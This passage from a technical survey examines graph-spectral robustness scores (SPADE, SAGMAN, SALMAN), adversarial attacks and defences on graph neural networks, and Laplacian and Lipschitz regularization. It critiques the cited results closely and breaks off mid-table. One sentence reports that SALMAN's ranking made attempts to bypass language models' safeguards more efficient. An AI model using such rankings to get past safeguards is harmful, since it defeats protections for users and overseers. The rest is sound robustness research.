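where X holds the node features and W is a weight matrix. Â is the adjacency matrix after linking each node to itself and rescaling by the degrees, so multiplying by it mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. If an attacker adds an edge between two nodes that each had d neighbours, each receives the other's features with weight 1/(d + 2). In the version of CiteSeer, another citation network, that Cheng and colleagues used, a node has 3.5 neighbours on average. One false citation can therefore receive nearly a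 fifth of the weight in the mix.

Cheng and colleagues advise against using the citation graph as the input graph. Their score assumes that the samples lie near a low-dimensional surface, which may not be true of a raw graph with node features. The citation graph also leaves out the features. Two papers with almost the same words are far apart on it if no short chain of citations connects them, even though a GNN receives nearly the same features for both. Two papers on different subjects are close if one cites the other, so a GNN that correctly separates them appears to distort the distance.

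### SAGMAN's pipeline

SAGMAN builds a new input graph from the citations and the features together:

1. Compute the k lowest nonconstant eigenvectors of the given graph's Laplacian, and divide each by the square root of its eigenvalue.
2. Append these k coordinates to each node's features.
3. Build a dense kNN graph from the combined vectors and prune it to get the input graph.
4. Build the output graph in the same way from the GNN's class probabilities.
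5. Compute the leading generalized eigenvectors of the two Laplacians, and score each node as SPADE scores a sample.

The coordinates from step 1 approximate effective resistance, so the squared distance between two nodes in step 3 is

(approximate resistance between p and q) + ‖x_p − x_q‖²,

where x_p and x_q are the nodes' original features. The balance between the two terms depends on the features' units. If two papers differ in 20 words and each word is recorded as 0 or 1, the features contribute 20. A chain of three citations with no alternative route contributes at most 3. Without rescaling, the citations could therefore have little influence on the new graph.

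Cheng and colleagues suggest using about ten eigenvectors per class, or about 70 for Cora's seven classes. They expect the method to work best on graphs with a large eigengap, which is a jump between consecutive eigenvalues. A large eigengap means the graph divides cleanly into clusters, so a few eigenvectors describe most of its structure.

The paper's algorithm box swaps the two Laplacians in the eigenproblem, although its text does not, and this would make the scores wrong. Swapping them keeps the same eigenvectors but reverses their ranking. In the four-sample example, the eigenvectors ranked first would all give samples 1 and 4 equal values, so the edge between them, which is the most distorted, would score zero. The box also omits the eigenvalue weights. It runs the GNN on the rebuilt graph instead of the original one, so the scores would describe the GNN's behaviour on a graph that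 its users never give it.

### Stable and unstable nodes under attack

To test the scores, Cheng and colleagues labelled the lowest-scoring 1% of nodes stable and the highest-scoring 1% unstable. On Cora, each group has about 25 nodes. They then attacked a GCN with Nettack, which changes a few edges or features to make the network misclassify a chosen node. The table gives the average cosine similarity between a node's outputs before and after the attack, where 1 means the output vector kept its direction.

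| Attack level | Original graphs: stable, unstable | With SAGMAN's embedding: stable, unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.96 | 0.99, 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.81, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.81 |

Nodes labelled stable change less than those labelled unstable at every level when the embedding step is included, but they change more when it is omitted.

The values 0.90, 0.84 and 0.81 appear in both halves of the table, for stable nodes in one and unstable nodes in the other. The two versions may have selected the same nodes and given them opposite labels, but a copying error would produce the same pattern. With the plain kNN graphs described earlier, the two groups did not differ. The choice of graph can therefore make the ranking correct, reversed or uninformative, and an analyst cannot tell which without running an attack.

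Cheng and colleagues tested the whole ranking on PubMed, a larger citation network. They added random noise to the features and measured the change in a GNN's predicted probabilities by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Nodes, by score | Noise level 0.4 | Noise level 0.8 | Noise level 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Middle 60% | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
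| Highest 20% | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.59 |

The scores identify the most stable fifth of the nodes fairly well, but they barely separate the most fragile fifth from the middle. This makes them less useful for a defence that concentrates on fragile nodes.

The best evidence for the scores comes from counting actual errors. Cheng and colleagues used each of three methods to choose 40 target nodes on each of four citation networks: SAGMAN's scores, Nettack's selection rule and a ranking by the GCN's confidence. On Cora, Nettack succeeded on 39 of the nodes chosen by SAGMAN, 37 of those chosen by confidence and 29 of those chosen by Nettack's rule. SAGMAN's nodes were the easiest to attack in all eight combinations of network and attack. But its lead over the best alternative was sometimes a single node, and ranking by confidence doesn't require comparing graphs.

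Results for a recommendation system are weaker. Cheng and colleagues linked users of a film database to between one and five random new films and compared each user's ten recommendations before and after, using Jaccard similarity (the number of films on both lists divided by the number on either). The stable users' lists overlapped more however many films were added, but the gap ranged from 0.01 to 0.09 and did not grow with the number of films. The stable users' similarity was about 0.85 with both one and five added films, so much of the change may have had other causes.

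### Adding edges to the graph

SAGMAN's rebuilt graph can also serve as a defence. Replacing the original graph with it may lower accuracy, so Cheng and colleagues keep the original graph and add only the rebuilt graph's edges that connect different clusters from the pruning step.

The table gives a GCN's error rate on CiteSeer as the attacker changes more edges. GOOD-AT is an existing defence.

| Edges attacked | 25 | 109 | 219 | 302 | 410 | 550 |
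|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.297 | 0.321 | 0.359 | 0.378 | 0.406 | 0.430 |
| GOOD-AT | 0.281 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.284 | 0.286 | 0.292 |
| SAGMAN's edges | 0.281 | 0.280 | 0.281 | 0.282 | 0.281 | 0.284 |
| Both | 0.268 | 0.270 | 0.268 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.270 |

With 550 edges attacked, the added edges lower the error from 0.43 to 0.28. GOOD-AT achieves most of this improvement too, with an error less than one point higher. Using both lowers the error further, so the two defences seem to work in different ways.

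One plausible explanation is that the extra edges dilute the influence of false ones. A false neighbour gets nearly a fifth of the weight at a node with 3.5 neighbours, but about a twelfth at a node with ten. Any sensible extra edges would have this effect, including edges between papers with similar words. Adding the same number of ordinary nearest-neighbour edges would show how much depends on the particular edges SAGMAN adds.

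In another experiment, Nettack attacked the nodes that SAGMAN ranked least stable. On Cora, attacking the least stable 20% raised the error from 2% to 92% on the original graph. With the added edges, the error was 8% both before and after the attack, so the defence raised the error on clean data but seems to have blocked the attack completely. On CiteSeer, the added edges reduced the error after the attack from 85% to 28% but raised the clean error from 3% to 8%.

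An attack may have no effect because it was designed for a different target. If Nettack chose its changes using the original graph, the result shows resistance only to a transferred attack, and an attacker who knew about the new edges might do better. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) attribute vulnerability to feature changes largely to node degree and note that many GNN defences have proved fragile under attacks adapted to them.

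### Removing high-scoring edges

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* (Wang, 2025) takes the opposite approach and deletes edges. Wang first trains a two-layer GCN on CiteSeer. The input graph is the citation graph, and the output graph is a kNN graph built from each node's 64 hidden-layer values. Wang then removes the 20% of citations with the highest SPADE edge scores and trains a new GCN on the remaining graph.

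The attack adds false citations. It links each test paper that the original GCN classifies correctly to the paper from another class that is most similar in the hidden layer. Wang adds the same false citations to the original and pruned graphs and tests both networks without retraining them.

| False citations, as a share of original edges | Accuracy, original graph | Accuracy, pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
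| None | 68.4% | 66.2% |
| 5% | 67.6% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| 15% or more | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Pruning makes the accuracy nearly constant but lowers it by 2.2 points on clean data, the same amount by which the strongest attack lowers the unpruned network's accuracy. The unpruned network is more accurate under the two weaker attacks. Under the strongest, the pruned network is 0.1 points more accurate, or one paper in the standard test set of 1,000. The attack has no valid edges left after 678, about 15% of the original number, so the larger budgets that Wang lists all give the same result.

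Even a larger lead would be hard to trust. Wang reports each network's best test accuracy over 200 rounds of training, which inflates both figures by an unknown amount. The attack uses the original network's hidden layer, so the pruned network faces a transferred attack. Wang also doesn't test whether deleting a random 20% of citations works as well, though this might make the network less sensitive to edges in general. The input graph is the raw citation graph, the same choice that reversed the labels in SAGMAN's test. Wang announces three architectures and three datasets but reports results only for a GCN on CiteSeer.

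*Improving Graph Neural Networks via Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (Wang, 2024) uses the scores to select nodes instead of edges. A GNN classifies only a small set of robust nodes, connected by a new kNN graph. Because the GNN is weak on fragile nodes, the method instead gives every other node the class with the nearest centroid (average feature vector). Wang reports a significant gain in accuracy.

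### Choosing a graph operator

The same kind of eigenvalue can help to design a GNN before training. A graph operator is the matrix that a GNN uses to mix neighbouring nodes, such as  in a GCN, the plain adjacency matrix or a Laplacian. Choosing one normally means training a network with each. Abbahaddou (2026), in *Which Graph Shift Operator?*, instead applies each candidate to the node features, builds a kNN graph of the results and compares it with a label graph that joins all nodes of the same class. The maximum spectral distortion is the largest λ that satisfies

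L_Y v = λL_Z v,

where L_Y belongs to the label graph and L_Z to the feature graph. The operator with the smallest value is the one to use.

The two Laplacians are again in the opposite order from SPADE's, this time for a good reason. The label graph has a separate component for each class, so SPADE's order would give an infinite eigenvalue whenever the feature graph was connected. But the reversal also changes what the eigenvalue means. It is high when nodes of the same class lie in poorly connected parts of the feature graph, and adding edges between different classes to that graph can only lower it. Abbahaddou instead takes a high value as a sign that nodes with similar features belong to different classes.

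The choices still worked well in two-layer networks, with an operator selected separately for each layer. Accuracy was 68.89% on CiteSeer, compared with 68.74% for the best single operator, and 79.27% on a network of computer products, compared with 69.32%. The selected networks also train one layer at a time, so the operators may not account for the whole gain. These experiments measure accuracy on clean data, not whether a lower eigenvalue makes a GNN harder to attack.

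A largest eigenvalue describes only the worst case. Zhang et al. (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, study how far a GCN's outputs move across the whole distribution of node data when the graph changes. This broader measure may be more relevant when edge errors are accidental rather than adversarial.

### Turning sentences into vectors

For language models, SALMAN needs one vector per text at the input and one at the output. Cheng and colleagues use the model's internal activations for these. Individual words would be unsuitable because replacing a word can move its vector a long way, and because texts differ in length. They also avoid using generated words for the output, since a model often picks them partly at random.

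In each layer of a transformer, several attention heads combine information from different parts of the text. SALMAN averages the heads' outputs to get one vector aₜ for each token t (a word or part of a word). It then takes a weighted sum,

v = Σₜ αₜaₜ,

with weights αₜ that add up to 1 and come from a softmax over the averaged attention outputs. The vector from the first layer represents the input and the vector from the last layer represents the output. These vectors hardly vary between runs. For BERT on a question-answering dataset, the similarity between repeated runs was 0.23 for token vectors and 1.00 for the pooled ones.

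SPADE needs only a model's inputs and outputs, but SALMAN also needs its hidden activations. The model's developer can compute the SALMAN score, as can anyone using an open-weight model, but an outside user of a closed model usually cannot. The score also leaves out the step from a replaced word to the first layer's vector and the step from the last layer to a label or next word, so a model with a fragile final step could still score well.

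Both graphs start as kNN graphs of these vectors and go through the same pruning as SAGMAN's. The whole computation took 11 minutes on a dataset of about 67,000 texts and 1.7 hours on one of about 393,000.

### Stretching and collapsing

SALMAN treats a text as fragile if the model stretches its distances to other texts or shrinks them. With γ for the DMD, the score of text p is the average over its neighbours q of

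γ(p, q)³ + γ(p, q)⁻³.

A pair with γ = 1 contributes 2, the smallest possible amount. A pair with γ = 4 or γ = 1/4 contributes about 64. In practice, SALMAN replaces the cubes with eigenvector distances, and the two are proportional only under restrictive conditions.

The definition of a neighbour matters more here than in SPADE. Suppose a model maps four texts in a row to the corners of a square, the reverse of the original four-sample example. Texts 1 and 4 move from opposite ends of the row to adjacent corners, so their DMD is 1/4. Every pair of neighbours on the input graph has a DMD of 3/4 and contributes about 2.8. If only input neighbours count, all four texts get the same score. Detecting the collapse between texts 1 and 4 requires counting neighbours on the output graph too. Cheng and colleagues define neighbours as those "in G_X and G_Y", which could mean neighbours in either graph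 or only those in both.

SALMAN's scores also depend on the scale of the vectors, because it uses the same distance-based edge weights as SAGMAN. If the last layer's vectors are three times as long as the first layer's, every resistance ratio is nine times as high. A pair whose relative position did not change then has γ = 9 instead of 1, and its stretching term is more than 500,000 times its collapsing term. The two terms are comparable only if the vectors from both layers have a common scale.

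Collapse is also not necessarily a fault. A model that judges whether film reviews are positive should give similar outputs for thousands of differently worded positive reviews. Collapse is harmful when it removes a difference that matters, such as whether a review contains the word "not", and the score does not use labels that could identify those cases.

Cheng and colleagues tested the collapsing term on three models and two datasets. They ranked texts with and without the term, altered the texts and compared how much the model's vectors changed. Adding the term widened the gap in cosine similarity between robust and fragile texts in all six cases, by 0.0001 to 0.0228. The three largest gains were all on RTE, which has only about 2,500 texts, so 1% is about 25 texts. On film reviews, the gain was close to 0.01 for GPT-2 and 0.0011 or less for the other two models.

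### Tests on altered sentences

The main test compares the 1% of texts with the lowest scores and the 1% with the highest. Cheng and colleagues made the same number of small edits (deletions, insertions and swaps) in both groups and measured the cosine similarity between each text's vectors before and after the edits. SST-2 contains film reviews labelled positive or negative. MNLI contains pairs of sentences labelled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

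| Model | SST-2: robust, fragile | MNLI: robust, fragile |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.991, 0.871 | 0.990, 0.941 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999, 0.990 | 0.999, 0.993 |
| DistilBERT | 0.996, 0.940 | 0.997, 0.965 |
| ALBERT | 0.996, 0.828 | 0.995, 0.871 |
| GPT-2 | 0.999, 0.915 | 0.999, 0.990 |
| LLaMA-7B-v2 | 0.987, 0.916 | 0.993, 0.984 |

All 12 comparisons go in the expected direction, but the gap is below 0.01 for RoBERTa on both datasets and for GPT-2 and LLaMA on MNLI. Cheng and colleagues also compared SALMAN with two simpler rankings, using GPT-2 and word changes made with the language software spaCy. The Euclidean ranking uses the size of each text's embedding, and the Jacobian ranking uses the model's derivatives. The table gives the robust group's similarity minus the fragile group's, so a negative number means the ranking was backwards.

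| Ranking | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | −0.0033 | 0.0020 |
| Jacobian | −0.0001 | 0.0149 |
| SALMAN | 0.0209 | 0.0265 |

SALMAN has the largest gap on both datasets, but its settings vary with the test. For GPT-2 on MNLI, k is 50 for the simple edits, 70 for spaCy and 20 for a third set of attacks. The score does not depend on the attack, so there is no reason to change k between attacks except to get a better result. A fairer comparison would fix k in advance. The ranking does not seem to depend on the exact value of k, since GPT-2's robust and fragile film reviews remained clearly separated at k = 15, 20 and 30.

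Embedding similarity is only a partly independent test of the scores. The edited sentences played no part in computing the scores, so the result is not circular, and it is better evidence than comparing edge scores with distances on the same graphs. But the scores and the test both rely on the model's internal vectors, which can move without changing the model's answer. For GPT-2 on film reviews, Cheng and colleagues also measured KL divergence, which was 0.19 for fragile texts and below 0.000001 for robust ones. Counting changed answers would show more directly whether the fragile texts cause errors.

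Text length could explain some of the gap. Deleting one word from a four-word phrase removes a quarter of it, while deleting one from a 40-word sentence removes 2.5%. Giving both groups the same number of edits does not correct for this. If short texts tend to get high scores, ranking by length might work as well as SALMAN, and the comparisons with the two simpler rankings don't test this.

Cheng and colleagues also report that the ranking made attempts to bypass language models' safeguards more efficient.

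### Fine-tuning on fragile sentences

Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a task by training it further on examples. Cheng and colleagues gave fragile examples more weight in this stage. They combined the weights with ROSE, a method that discards parameter updates if they make the model's outputs vary too much when some neurons are switched off at random. If w(x) is the weight of text x, the combined loss is the average of

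w(x) · (task loss on x) + μ · (variation in outputs).

The constant μ sets the strength of ROSE's penalty. The most fragile quarter of the texts can have a weight of 2, the most robust 5% have a weight near 0, and the weights of the rest fall from 1 to 0.

RoBERTa was tested on ordinary examples from GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and on AdvGLUE, a version altered to fool language models. In the RTE task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in the QNLI task, it decides whether a passage answers a question.

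| Task | GLUE, ROSE alone | GLUE, with SALMAN's weights | AdvGLUE, ROSE alone | AdvGLUE, with SALMAN's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.84% | 94.84% | 37.67% | 41.22% |
| RTE | 78.34% | 78.34% | 35.49% | 40.75% |
| QNLI | 92.19% | 92.81% | 44.19% | 48.02% |

The weights raise accuracy on altered text by 3.6 to 5.3 points without lowering it on ordinary text. This is the strongest practical result for SALMAN because it is measured in correct answers. But on text designed to cause errors, the improved models still score below the roughly 50% that random guessing would get, since each task has two possible answers.

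The gains may also come from very few examples. AdvGLUE's public development set has 148 examples each for SST-2 and QNLI and 81 for RTE. If the accuracies were measured on that set, each gain amounts to four to six more correct answers. Repeated runs would show whether the gains exceed the normal variation between runs. Assigning the same weights to texts at random, or giving the highest weights to the texts with the highest loss, would test whether the ranking matters.

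In a separate experiment without ROSE, the weights fell steadily from 1 for the most fragile text to 0 for the most robust. GPT-2's accuracy on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, rose from 74.7% to 77.1%, while its accuracy on SST-2 did not change. The fine-tuned model's last layer also stayed closer to the pretrained version, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign of less overfitting. But the model may have changed less because many texts had almost no weight. Testing random weights would help to separate these explanations too.

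### Model size and other spectral methods

The models in these experiments were already old or small when SALMAN appeared in August 2025. BERT dates from 2018, GPT-2 from 2019, and the largest model in the sentence tests has seven billion parameters. The tasks use one or two sentences with a fixed set of answers. Current language models write long answers, use tools and work through many steps, and pooling each text into a single vector may obscure the step where a small change alters the outcome. The method could run on larger open models, but its results on BERT and GPT-2 do not show how well it would rank inputs to those larger models.

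Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, apply eigenvectors to transformers without a graph of the data. If J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the model's derivatives at one input, a small change δ in the input embedding changes the output by a squared distance of about

δ′J′Jδ.

Eigenvectors of J′J with large eigenvalues are directions in which the model is sensitive, while those with eigenvalue zero are directions in which the output stays the same to first order. Benfenati and colleagues follow the zero-eigenvalue directions to find sets of inputs that the model treats as equivalent. This approach needs derivatives and describes one input at a time, but it covers every direction around that input, including directions where the dataset has no neighbouring text.

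## Training networks to be smooth on the data graph

SPADE, SAGMAN and SALMAN compute their scores from a trained network. The graph Laplacian can also be used during training, in a loss term that penalises the network for giving different outputs to neighbouring samples. This penalty usually needs no adversarial attack, unlike score-guided adversarial training, which changes the perturbed images the network trains on.

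### Manifold regularization

Mikhail Belkin, Partha Niyogi and Vikas Sindhwani proposed manifold regularization in 2006 as a way to learn from unlabelled data, as Jin and Rinard (2020) recount in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*. The training problem becomes

minimize over θ the average over i of ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + β · v′Lv.

Here v holds the network's output on each sample, L is the Laplacian of the input graph and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the network has several outputs, v′Lv is summed over them. Since v′Lv is the sum of squared output differences across edges, the graph can include unlabelled samples. With enough samples, the sum (suitably rescaled) approaches the average squared gradient of the network's output along the data manifold.

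A network can have a low average penalty and still change sharply between neighbouring samples. Suppose 1,001 samples lie in a row, joined by 1,000 edges of weight 1. If a network's output rises by 0.1 across every edge, its penalty is 1,000 × 0.1² = 10. If the output is constant except for a jump of 3 across one edge, the penalty is 3² = 9. Other things being equal, training favours the network with the jump, although its largest step is 30 times as large.

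The penalty limits the largest step, because no single term can exceed the sum, but the limit is loose. A penalty of 10 guarantees only that no step is larger than √10, or about 3.2, even when every step is 0.1.

### Raising the exponent

Replacing the squares with higher powers gives large differences more influence. The p-Laplacian penalty is

J_p(v) = Σ over edges of (wᵢⱼ|vᵢ − vⱼ|)ᵖ,

where p is now the exponent. In the row of samples, p = 4 gives the steady rise a penalty of 0.1 and the jump a penalty of 81, so the preference reverses.

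As p grows, the p-th root of J_p approaches the largest weighted output difference across any edge. If each weight is 1 divided by the distance between the two samples, this limit is the steepest slope across any edge, which is a Lipschitz constant restricted to the graph's edges. In the four-sample example, the network maps the corners of a square to 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the output differences across the four edges are 1, 1, 1 and 3. The p-th root of J_p is 3.46 for p = 2, 3.03 for p = 4 and almost exactly 3 for p = 10.

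Larger graphs need a larger exponent p to keep the root close to the steepest slope, because with M edges the root can exceed that slope by a factor of up to M^(1/p). A kNN graph of 60,000 images with k = 10 has at least 300,000 edges. For M = 300,000, M^(1/p) is about 548 at p = 2, 1.9 at p = 20 and 1.13 at p = 100.

The limiting case, p = ∞, is called Lipschitz learning or infinity-Laplacian learning. Suppose an unlabelled node has four equally weighted neighbours with values 0, 0, 0 and 1. With p = 2, the best value for the node is the neighbours' average, 0.25. With p = ∞, it is 0.5, the midpoint between the smallest and largest values. Adding ten more neighbours with value 0 would lower the average to 0.07 but would not change the midpoint.

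El Alaoui, Cheng and colleagues (2016) analysed a drawback of this insensitivity to the number of neighbours in *Asymptotic behavior of ℓ_p-based Laplacian regularization in semi-supervised learning*. They held the number of labelled points fixed and let the number of unlabelled points in a d-dimensional region grow without limit. In this limit, the data's density affects the learned function less as p rises, and not at all at p = ∞. They also constructed a one-dimensional problem where p = 2 gives lower error than p = ∞ because it adapts to the density.

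A small p fails in a different way, by allowing the function to spike at the labelled points. A function that is constant except for a spike of height 1 and width r at each labelled point has a slope of about 1/r over a volume proportional to rᵈ, so its penalty is proportional to r^(d−p). When p is less than d, the penalty approaches zero as the spikes narrow. El Alaoui and colleagues predict spikes whenever p ≤ d and smooth functions when p ≥ d + 1, and they recommend p = d + 1 as the best compromise. On a ten-dimensional manifold that would mean p = 11, far above the usual 2. Such a spike is also an extreme case of adversarial vulnerability, since the function has the right value at a labelled point and a different value right beside it.

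Later work qualifies both findings. Slepčev and Thorpe (2017) show in *Analysis of p-Laplacian Regularization in Semi-Supervised Learning* that the result also depends on how quickly the radius for connecting points shrinks as unlabelled data accumulate, so choosing p correctly is not enough. *Consistency of Lipschitz learning with infinite unlabeled data and finite labeled data* (2017) proves that Lipschitz learning remains well behaved with few labels, but that edge weights tuned to the local density make it highly sensitive to the distribution of the data. *Continuum limit of hypergraph p-Laplacian equations on point clouds* (2026) describes another compromise, which combines the ordinary Laplacian with the infinity-Laplacian. Computing time is also becoming less of an obstacle to using large exponents. The solver in *A Near-Linear-Time Solver for Graph p-Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning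 via Continuation in p* (2026) changes p gradually instead of solving the hardest problem from scratch.

### Laplacian Networks

In deep networks, a penalty can act on every layer. Lassance, Gripon and Ortega (2018) do this in *Laplacian Networks*, which limits how much each layer changes the separation between classes. Training works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of 100 images through the network. After each ReLU, build a graph whose edge weights are the cosine similarities between the images' representations.
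2. For each class, form an indicator vector s with 1 for images of that class and 0 for the rest.
3. Compute s′Ls for every class and add up the results.
4. Take the absolute change in this total from each layer to the next, average over the layers, multiply by 0.01 and add the result to the loss.

As before, when s is the indicator vector of a class, s′Ls is the cut between that class and all other images. Adding up the cuts for all classes counts each edge between classes twice, so the penalty depends only on the total similarity between images of different classes. In the four-sample example, suppose samples 1 and 2 form one class and samples 3 and 4 the other. A layer that turned the cycle into the path would lower each class's cut from 2 to 1, giving a penalty of 2.

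The penalty depends only on the total, so a layer could pull one pair of images from different classes together and push another pair apart by the same amount without being penalized. Lassance and colleagues got their best results by replacing L with L², which reduces this problem. The quantity s′L²s adds up the square of each image's total edge weight across the class boundary, so it rises when that weight is concentrated in a few images.

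Lassance and colleagues motivate the method with the asymptotic result that the highest graph frequency (Laplacian eigenvalue) in a class indicator converges to the peak density of the data where classes overlap. Real classes usually overlap a little, so a network that separates them completely has probably overfitted. This is a reason to slow the separation down, but the method does not guarantee a limit on how far an output moves when an input changes.

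The Laplacian penalty was tested on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer PreActResNet, using ten trained networks per method. It was compared with Parseval training, which keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal so that layers stretch distances less. The Laplacian penalty slightly lowered accuracy on clean images but raised it under Gaussian noise and under attack by the fast gradient sign method. Combining the two methods worked best against both the noise and the attack. When each neuron's value had a 40% chance of being erased, Parseval networks did worse than ordinary ones, and networks with the Laplacian penalty did best. The networks with the Laplacian penalty also kept more accuracy after their weights were rounded from 32 bits to 5.

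The attacks, the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that fools the network), were weak by later standards and don't replace a PGD test. Jin and Rinard list a CIFAR-10 network that was trained against single-step attacks and had 90.3% accuracy on clean images but 0.0% under PGD.

Two methods use related penalties for other purposes. *Graph Your Own Prompt* (2025) pulls a layer's similarity graph towards the graph of the network's predictions, whereas *Laplacian Networks* discourages abrupt changes between layers. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* (2025) adds a Laplacian penalty to sparse autoencoders, which decompose a language model's activations into features. The penalty's graph connects neurons instead of samples, so smoothness on it does not imply that similar inputs get similar outputs.

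### Minimizing loss under a Lipschitz constraint

A penalty lets training accept a steep slope in exchange for a lower loss elsewhere, while a constraint rules the slope out. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) notes that Lipschitz learning with cross-entropy usually replaces the constraint with a penalty. Krishnan, Al Makdah and Pasqualetti (2020) keep the constraint in *Lipschitz Bounds and Provably Robust Training by Laplacian Smoothing*:

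minimize over f the expected loss of f(x), subject to a Lipschitz constant of at most K.

If the loss itself has Lipschitz constant C, an attack of radius ε can raise the expected loss by at most C·K·ε.

The standard way to handle a constraint is to add a term to the loss that charges a price for violating it. Here the price t(x) ≥ 0 can differ at every input. The solution is a saddle point: f minimizes the combined objective and t maximizes it. Krishnan and colleagues prove that there is exactly one, and that it satisfies the Poisson equation

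−(1/ρ) ∇·(ρ t ∇f) + g = 0,

where ρ is the density of the data and g(x) is the average derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x. The same kind of equation describes steady heat flow through a material with conductivity t. The loss pulls each output towards its label, and the first term evens the outputs out, but only where t is positive. The theorem adds that t(x) = 0 wherever the slope of f is below K. The smoothing therefore acts only where the constraint is active, unlike v′Lv, which smooths everywhere.

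In the four-sample example, suppose the target outputs are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the loss is the sum of squared errors, the square has sides of length 1, and the limit is K = 1. The best outputs under the constraint are 1, 1, 2 and 2. Samples 2 and 3 keep their targets, and only the edge between samples 1 and 4 has a positive Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary manifold regularization needs β = 0.81 to reduce the difference between the outputs for samples 1 and 4 to 1, and it then gives 1.00, 1.24, 1.76 and 2.00. This also brings the outputs for samples 2 and 3 closer together, although the slope between them was already within the limit.

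To solve the problem on real data, Krishnan and colleagues choose n points Xᵢ as the vertices of a graph and assign every training image to its nearest vertex. Each vertex gets an output vᵢ, subject to ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖ ≤ K‖Xᵢ − Xⱼ‖ on every edge. A primal-dual algorithm then alternates between two updates:

- Move the outputs v a small step to lower the loss plus the smoothing term, which uses a Laplacian with edge weights tᵢⱼwᵢⱼ.
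- Raise tᵢⱼ on edges that violate the limit and lower it on the others, but never below zero.

The graph problem is convex, so the algorithm converges to the optimum. (The printed objective has K where squaring the constraint gives K².)

### Where the Lipschitz constraint holds

The theorem assumes that the inputs fill a convex region with a continuous density and that the loss is strictly convex. Under those assumptions the bound covers the whole region, but the assumption about the inputs conflicts with the idea that images lie near a thin manifold. The theorem also optimizes over all Lipschitz functions rather than only those a particular network can represent. The algorithm produces a table of vertex outputs and does not train a neural network.

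The constraint applies only to pairs of vertices that share an edge. The outputs at vertices further apart can differ by up to K times the length of the shortest path between them, which may be much longer than the straight-line distance. A new input gets the output of its nearest vertex, so the output jumps wherever the nearest vertex changes, and the finished classifier has no finite Lipschitz constant.

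A standard formula would repair this. For a single output, the function

f(x) = min over i of (vᵢ + K‖x − Xᵢ‖)

has Lipschitz constant at most K everywhere and agrees with the table at the vertices, provided that every pair of vertices satisfies the constraint. The MNIST experiment used 5,000 vertices with 5 neighbours each. That gives at most 25,000 edges, while the formula needs about 12.5 million pairs.

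In that experiment, accuracy and confidence on test images rose with K, but the classifier's confidence also changed more under bounded perturbations. The constraint was active for K below 175. Krishnan and colleagues conclude that robustness trades off against performance. They also study the reverse problem of minimizing the Lipschitz constant while keeping the loss within a margin of its best value. They prove that solutions of p-Laplacian problems converge to a solution of the reverse problem as p grows, and use the solution for each p as the starting point for p + 1.

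For two classes on a square, the accuracy of these solutions stayed at 0.93 until the loss margin reached 0.25, then dropped to 0.54. Confidence fell smoothly to 0.5 over the same range. Much of the trade-off is therefore between the Lipschitz constant and confidence. This need not affect robustness, because rescaling the class scores leaves the safe radius m/K unchanged.

### Weights that follow the steepest slopes

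Cerviño, Chamon and colleagues (2022) apply a similar idea to neural networks in *Learning Globally Smooth Functions on Manifolds*. Among networks that meet a target average loss, they look for the one with the smallest Lipschitz constant, measuring distance along the data manifold. Unlike Krishnan and colleagues, who assign a Lagrange multiplier to each edge of the graph, they assign one to each sample.

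Let gᵢ be the squared slope of the network at sample i, and give each of the N samples a weight tᵢ ≥ 0 so that the weights average 1. Then

max over t of (1/N) Σ tᵢgᵢ = max over i of gᵢ,

because the sum is largest when all the weight is on the steepest sample. With equal weights, the left side is the average squared slope, which is the manifold regularization penalty. Letting the weights adapt turns the average into the worst case without a large exponent. In practice, the algorithm repeats four steps:

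1. Estimate the slope at each sample as the largest ratio of output difference to distance among its neighbours.
2. Update the network to lower the loss plus the weighted average of squared slopes.
3. Give the loss more importance if it is above its target, and less if it is below.
4. Raise each sample's weight in proportion to its squared slope, then adjust the weights so that they average 1 again.

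Like score-guided adversarial training, this method concentrates on the samples where the network is most sensitive, but it recomputes the sample weights throughout training instead of fixing them at the start.

With high probability, some minimizer of the weighted objective has a maximum squared slope over the whole manifold, not just the sampled points, that is close to the best possible value. The gap depends on the number of samples, how well the network class can approximate other functions and their gradients, and how far the training loss is from its target. The guarantee requires the loss to be convex, bounded and Lipschitz continuous. Gradient descent on a neural network may not find this minimizer.

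A further assumption, which is harder to accept, is that the gradients of any two networks in the class differ by at most a constant times the difference in their outputs at the same point. Cerviño and colleagues state that this holds for networks with smooth activations such as tanh. But tanh(x) and tanh(2x) are both 0 at x = 0, where their slopes are 1 and 2, so the assumption as printed fails even for a single neuron. The assumption also rules out much of what makes adversarial examples difficult, which is that correct outputs at a point do not determine the slope there.

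The convergence proof for the weighted-Laplacian version of the algorithm requires weights that vary smoothly and stay above a positive minimum. The method works by concentrating weight on a few samples, which works against these conditions, and Cerviño and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may be hard to ensure.

The experiments compared four kinds of training on physical tasks. A ground robot's network predicted the error of a motion model on grass and on pavement, and a quadrotor's network predicted the quadrotor's next state. In a simulated navigation task, success meant reaching a goal from a random start without a collision. Ambient regularization penalizes variation over the whole input space, and the robot and quadrotor tests implemented it with weight decay.

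| Training | Error, grass | Error, pavement | Error, quadrotor | Successes in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.42 | 0.0120 | 0.00666 | 85 |
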